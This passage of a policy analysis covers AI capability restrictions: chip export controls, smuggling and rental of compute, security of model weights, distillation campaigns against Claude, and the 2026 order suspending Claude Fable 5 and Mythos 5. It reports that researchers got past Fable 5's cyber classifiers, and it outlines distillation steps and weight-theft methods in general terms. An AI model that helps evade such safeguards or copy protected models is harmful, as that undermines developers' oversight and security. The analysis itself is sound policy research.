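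Individual data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for modern AI servers, which left four buildings, three of them apparently running. They inferred which chips were installed from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

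That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites that the researchers examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger is also not a purely domestic achievement. Most of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and analysts who took a 910C apart found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

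Huawei is even further behind in total output. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range.

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Of its 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently, and about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

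These forecasts depend on how fast Chinese memory production grows, which is hard to predict. But Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic assumption, that China increases the wafers it devotes to HBM eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia would probably make in 2028.

### Resale, rental and foreign factories

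Chinese companies have obtained a great deal of computing power despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First they added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total for allegations that might be false and increased it for undetected smuggling. They had no good way to measure how much smuggling goes undetected, so they assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of it. They then made a separate estimate from the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the amount each one sold. The two methods gave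 medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

Trade statistics are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Most known smuggling works through resale. A company outside China buys chips it is allowed to have, and some of them end up in China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, but in the indictment they specified only $510 million worth that reached China. The cloud company Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

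The government has responded with prosecutions, the new licence requirement for five countries, and, on 23 November, Entity List designations for Megaspeed and six other firms. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the firms would divert chips. Megaspeed's listing came late. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) cites reports that the listing had stalled for months and that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security.

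Renting chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them, since the chips never enter China and the customer sends its work over the internet. According to Epoch AI, this was generally legal before November 2026, though Morrison Foerster noted that the new rule includes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements. In October, before the rule appeared, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post estimate that China was renting about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

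| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, total through 2025 | 660,000 | Epoch AI |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies in 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews |
| Made by Nvidia in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

If these figures are roughly right, China rented more computing power in 2026 than Huawei made, so the November rule closes off a bigger source than any crackdown on smuggling could. A company can still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that is a poor way to train one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

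Chinese designers have also had chips made in foreign factories, which is how TSMC's dies got into Huawei's products. The third change in the November rule addresses this. Memory could also be smuggled, but Epoch AI estimated that even an implausibly large flow, costing over $40 billion in one year, would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Do the controls slow China or build up its industry?

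The production figures are the best evidence that the controls slow China down. SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs, Huawei cannot buy enough memory, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

The controls have set back Chinese models much less than Chinese chips. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the usual gap at three to six months and said it was small because of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models. In November 2026 the American government and laboratories acted against all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might now fall as much as nine months behind, which would be a real loss for Chinese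 laboratories but still much less than the four-year gap in chips.

Opponents of the controls argue that they give Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Some evidence supports his first claim. Huawei's output nearly doubled, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI pointed out that Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps the company fix them.

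TechNode reported that DeepSeek, which had failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a model is easier for Huawei's chips than training one, and often depends less on calculating speed than on how fast a chip can read from memory. Epoch AI thought the better version of the Ascend 950 might match Nvidia's B300 in memory-reading speed per dollar.

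Huawei is also trying to do without the machines it cannot buy by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Huawei hopes to reach a level of chipmaking by 2031 that TSMC plans to reach in 2028. Nvidia will reportedly stack its own, denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei's first Ascend chip with LogicFolding.

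The second half of Huang's argument, that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, is weaker because China has restricted the chips itself. It restricted the H20 after the United States allowed sales again, and let in only a limited number of H200s after the United States allowed those.

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use, including what they rent abroad:

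| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms may rent from large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: strong enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and looser ones keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give a larger lead before then, twelvefold in 2027 compared with sevenfold under looser ones. On these numbers, his argument depends on what happens after 2030, when China might have a strong industry and the United States would have much less left to withhold. Rhodium Group's scenarios cannot show what would happen then, and Rhodium Group assumes in them that the government stops both smuggling and unregulated rental.

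The two sides also disagree about how much a few years of extra lead are worth. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls expect that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, and that whoever develops such systems first could gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that it would be too risky for the United States to slow its own development for safety unless China slows down as well. Huang and his allies expect AI to keep improving gradually, in which case a temporary lead matters less than sales and influence.

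### How chips meet the eight conditions

Chips are clearly a physical bottleneck, and few companies control the top of the supply chain. Ownership of finished chips is also fairly concentrated, since five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Controls are harder to enforce further down the chain, among dealers and small cloud companies. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, where selling them is not a crime.

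There is no other source of comparable chips, and there probably will not be one before 2030. The gap between Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's is growing, and Epoch AI expected it to go from about 7 times to about 17.5 times within a year. In the 1990s, by contrast, ordinary computers kept catching up with the export threshold.

Export controls on chips can also remain effective despite some smuggling, because a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power and nobody can copy it. Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock, though that was enough to make a large difference to China.

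Controlled chips are only partly recognisable. Inspectors can identify one by its specifications but cannot easily tell what a customer is using it for, so the exemption for recommender systems is hard to police. The skill barrier does not stop China, whose laboratories already know how to train excellent models.

The controls do worst on civilian demand and acceptance. Almost every large company now wants AI chips, and restrictions cost Nvidia sales and third countries investment. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister predicted that the November rule would reduce demand for data centres across Southeast Asia, and Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee the centres (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China. Unlike the encryption rules, the chip controls do not raise a free-speech problem.

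Changes in US policy may weaken the controls more than smuggling does. The January 2026 rule could have allowed China to buy up to a million H200s, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025.

The discussion so far concerns a rival state that wants to train frontier models. The controls do little against a small group that only wants to run a finished one. Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 18 H100s, and smaller models need only one or two. One vendor in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Even under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s in one data centre without anyone needing a licence, which is enough to run more than thirty copies of Kimi K3. A user may not need any chips, because American companies and data centres abroad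 also run Chinese models on Nvidia chips for their customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

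## Closed model weights: theft and copying through queries

Laboratories have to guard the weights of their closed models, the ones they do not publish, because running a finished model takes so few chips. An outsider who wants such a model's capability can try to steal the weights, or can send the hosted model millions of questions and train another model on the answers.

### An unusual kind of secret

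A model's weights are a single file, often larger than a terabyte, whereas most industrial secrets are spread across a company's documents and its employees' memories. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, explained that this file contains the results of the developer's spending on chips, data and research, so a thief who has it can do without all three.

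The weights file is also easier to protect than a laboratory's other secrets. Many employees need to know how a model is designed, and they can remember it, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Most people who work with the weights never have to read the file, so a laboratory can let them run the model through an interface that does not allow copying.

The size of the file slows a thief down too. A server that answers in text needs to send out very little data, so a laboratory could limit its outgoing traffic. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 13 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes), and somebody might notice the theft in that time. A partial copy would be of little use, because each answer depends on calculations in all the model's layers.

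A complete copy, however, works exactly as well as the original. As with Wellerstein's example of a computer virus, the information is the finished product. RAND thought that, beyond the weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. It estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and thought the thief might work out the architecture from the file. Neither requirement is comparable to the years of training that a plutonium chemist needs.

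### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by their skill and resources and defined a security level to match each one:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
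| SL5 | The same agencies, when the weights are a top priority |

RAND collected 38 methods of attack to decide which defences belong at each level. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired and seizing the building by military force. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND then generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker categories of attacker.

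The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the judgements behind the top two levels are less reliable. RAND also warned that its estimates might be too low, because states develop methods that security experts do not know about.

Outsiders have little idea which level any laboratory meets. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, the speaker could give only a personal estimate because the laboratories' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was becoming less common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of detailed requirements for the top level, appeared only in 2026, which suggests that SL5 was still a goal then.

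The weights would be safest on a computer with no internet connection, but commercial laboratories, unlike weapons laboratories, may need to sell a hosted model's answers, which they cannot do from such a computer.

### Leaks and intrusions

When RAND published its study, it knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

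Public cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. A state that stole a frontier model would also have good reasons not to publish the weights, since doing so would reveal the theft and give the model to its rivals. The public is therefore more likely to hear about weights leaked online than about successful espionage.

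Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 showed that outsiders and employees could get at some of the leading laboratories' secrets. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices on about 30 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). The device was behind a television in an executive meeting room, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October (Radar Digital, *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room*, 2026). Officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

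A microphone would be much more useful for stealing training methods than for stealing weights. RAND noted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a person can give away some of these methods in a brief conversation.

The same autumn, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no weights were exposed. A company can keep its customer records and its weights on separate systems, so the incident is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

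### The export control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to add a legal barrier to the technical ones. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new category of controlled exports, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Faegre Drinker (2025) described exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users, provided that they took certain security measures.

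The rule did not cover open-weight models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explained that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed the threshold. The control was thus aimed at the frontier and had the "no other source" condition built in. Whenever a developer published a better open-weight model, every closed model weaker than it would have become exempt.

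A licence requirement does not stop theft, and laboratories did not want to give their weights away. In practice, the control would mostly have affected where they could store copies abroad and what cloud companies had to ask their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned that when a cloud company helped certain foreign customers train a powerful model, there was a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature". If they left without a licence, the cloud company could be held partly responsible.

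Sources disagree about when the control ended, and some say it was rescinded in May 2025. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a senior official told staff not to enforce it.

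However, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026), a decision by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Even the department's press release existed in two versions, one saying it had "announced" the rescission and the other that it had "initiated" it.

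The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and stated that nobody had ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster confirmed that ECCN 4E091 was among the provisions removed. The control on weights existed in law for 22 months, and officials had orders to ignore it for the last 18. Its history does not show whether licensing weights could work.

Even an enforced control would have covered only the file containing the weights. The law firm Wiley noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had long held that foreigners' remote use of software on an American server was not an export, so a foreign competitor could still have collected a model's answers.

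### Copying a model through its answers

RAND's 38 methods of attack include distillation, although the copier does not have to break into anything. It works roughly like this:

1. The copier picks a skill, such as programming, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. The copier sends the prompts to the hosted model, known as the teacher, and stores the answers. Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful.
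3. The copier throws away bad answers, for example programs that do not run.
4. The copier trains another model, the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word.

The student does not end up with the teacher's weights. It has different numbers that produce similar answers on the skills the copier chose.

A teacher can also help without supplying answers for the student to imitate. For reinforcement learning, the copier can have the teacher judge the student's attempts at practice tasks or write tens of thousands of new tasks.

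Distillation is a normal technique, and laboratories regularly use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes its use by competitors. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic made further accusations in June and September:

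| Laboratory | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million |

The June figure covers 22 April to 5 June and comes from a letter to US senators, which Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported. The September figure, from a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, covers a period starting in May, so the two Alibaba figures may count some of the same exchanges. By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories based in China, including the phone manufacturer Xiaomi. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one case of distillation involved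 its strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its February account, the laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data about how to reason. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model.

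### Can a laboratory stop it?

A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work, such as a request to analyse some data carefully, so Anthropic looks across accounts for huge numbers of similar prompts, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and a narrow focus on skills that are valuable for training. It has built software to detect both these patterns and users' attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It also shares its findings with other laboratories and cloud companies, and checks applicants for educational, research and startup accounts more carefully because resellers often abuse these accounts. It is working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which seems difficult because a good answer is useful for both purposes.

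These measures do not appear to have stopped the copying. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba alone in September than it had to all three laboratories in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but even when Anthropic detects a campaign and shuts it down, the copier keeps every answer it has already collected.

It is much less clear how much capability the laboratories gained. Anthropic argued in February that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they took from American models. But it published counts of exchanges and did not measure how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these laboratories and has campaigned for stricter chip controls. Most of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 considered the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including distillation,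 very uncertain.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student model learned. DeepSeek had one of the best-known models in China, yet it accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges in the February report. Still, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter, because even 1,000 well-chosen examples can help a student a great deal.

Distillation yields too little text to replace the first stage of training. If each of the 151 million exchanges in the September report had contained 1,000 words, they would total about 0.9 terabytes. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was trained on more than 10 terabytes. Copiers also need advanced chips, and Anthropic pointed out that chip controls therefore limit distillation too. Measuring how much the copied answers contributed to a model would require comparing it with a version trained without them, which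 the laboratory that built the model is best placed to do.

### How closed weights meet the eight conditions

Closed weights are easier to restrict because only a handful of companies have frontier models, though each keeps many copies to serve its customers. They are also easy to recognise, since a laboratory knows exactly which file it has to protect, whereas officials who restricted computers in the 1990s had to guess which machines were dangerous.

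Model weights have no physical bottleneck in the strict sense, because the file fits on a hard drive. The file's size gives guards some of the advantages of a physical bottleneck while it is inside the laboratory, but none once it has left. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but so few that chip controls would not stop them.

Keeping model weights secret places little burden on the public, since most customers want the model's answers and have no use for the weights. It therefore meets the sixth condition much better than the encryption controls did. Laboratories also accept it readily because the weights are their main commercial asset. Measures against distillation are more of a burden, since honest customers have to prove who they are and may get less useful answers.

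The fourth condition, that no other source exists, is the one closed weights meet least well against a rival state. Nobody can guess a model's weights, but a competent laboratory can train a partial substitute on answers the developer sells. A small criminal group cannot do this itself, but it may benefit later if the laboratory publishes the substitute's weights. Anthropic expects that such a substitute would probably lack the original model's safeguards. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones in time, even without copying.

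Using stolen weights takes almost no skill, and even one leak can defeat the restriction. The damage depends on whether the thief keeps the weights secret or publishes them. A state that keeps them secret gains an advantage that shrinks as newer models appear, and criminals don't get the model. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone with a few chips can run the model from then on, and better security can protect only the laboratory's later models.

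## Access to a hosted model: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off at any time, and a government can order the developer to do so. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

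### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block anything that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

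The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, he wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was needed. Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff.

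Anthropic complied that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it had to disable both models for all customers, though its older models stayed available. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also reach a hosted model through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig gave the examples of internal tools and autonomous agents that pass prompts along automatically. Anthropic may know which company pays for an account but not which employee wrote a prompt or what that employee's nationality is.

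### How the models came back

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that it could produce the same demonstration of an attack with every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the shutdown did not keep this capability from anyone who knew the technique. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders had little information with which to check its account because the government had not explained its concern in public.

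On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

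Before the withdrawal, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Because the old safeguards received the same assessment, it is hard to tell how much safer the new classifier made the model.

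Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had also promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

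Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

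He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the worry about those services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knew of no precedent for using such a worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

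Both grounds also depend on something being exported. Besides sending an item abroad, American law counts a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. This is treated as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague the plans for a controlled machine has exported them to China.

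A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but sees nothing like those plans, because the weights, architecture and source code stay with Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

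The bureau had also given three advisory opinions on cloud computing, and companies had relied on them for years:

1. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) held that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask customers their nationality. It does need a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles.
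2. In January 2011 the bureau considered foreign administrators who work for cloud companies and might see customers' controlled data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) discussed this opinion, under which the cloud company does not need a deemed-export licence for them.
3. In November 2014 the bureau answered a question about software that customers use online without downloading it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), an official replied that no export of software takes place, although "there may be export of technology in this context".

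The best argument on the government's side concerns the model's answers rather than its weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks are controlled items. If a model tells a foreigner how to build an attack tool, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and the developer has plainly released it to the user. Nobody can know beforehand which user will get past the safeguards, so the only sure way to prevent such an export is to block all foreigners. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless made a similar case for acting first and settling the technical facts later.

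There are good replies to this argument. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Mayer Brown observed that he also did not identify the controlled items that the models would help someone develop or use. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is only potential access, which the bureau had already said was not a release. Rozenshtein thought a complete ban on foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. His argument works well for answers that contain a working attack tool, so it would support an order to withhold those answers much better than one that also stops foreign users from getting help with a spreadsheet.

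Commerce could also have argued that access amounts to release because competitors can copy a model by distillation. The treatment of ordinary software weakens that argument, since the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Congress was meanwhile considering giving the bureau explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The summary on Congress Docket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction, over a network and from a different location. This seems to cover questions to a hosted model, if the model counts as such an item. However, the sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese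 companies renting chips. The Senate version also applies to "cloud infrastructure", a term that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises as too narrowly defined.

The bill was still pending in the Senate when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that Congress believed the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

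*Legion LegalTech v. United States* might have settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, but the court never ruled on the question. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers living in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that the models' answers might be "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the suit once the models were available again, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls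 in Law360* (2026).

### Hosting as a means of restriction

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled all access to both models through its own servers. Officials did not have to find dealers or smugglers or recover copies, and they needed no other physical bottleneck. No other restriction on AI has worked so quickly.

Hosting also limits the damage when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. The developer can update the safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. It cannot take back answers that users already have, but a bypass does not give anyone the model. All of this depends on the weights staying secret, because neither Anthropic nor Lutnick could switch off a stolen copy.

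The order's main practical weakness was that Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, although it knew exactly which models to restrict. With more notice, it might have done better by asking customers for identity documents when they signed up, but it would still have had to rely on business customers to check their own employees and contractors. A hosted model's classifiers also make mistakes, but they check for the dangerous requests the government was worried about, whoever sends them.

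The order harmed lawful users much more than the controls on 1990s supercomputers did. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom presumably had no interest in cyberattacks. Also, no skill barrier would protect the public if the safeguards failed, because a hosted model is built to be easy to use and can supply much of the expertise an attacker lacks.

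The restriction's effect on attackers depends on which capability the government had in mind. If Anthropic's tests are right, other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and an order to Anthropic could not affect those models. But Anthropic considered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Restricting it could deny attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere, at least until another developer caught up.

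Anthropic obeyed the order but objected publicly, and it supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for his legal basis and evidence, and whether models still in public use had the same abilities. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI. If they act on this, the United States may have encouraged new suppliers, as it arguably did when it made India wait for a supercomputer.

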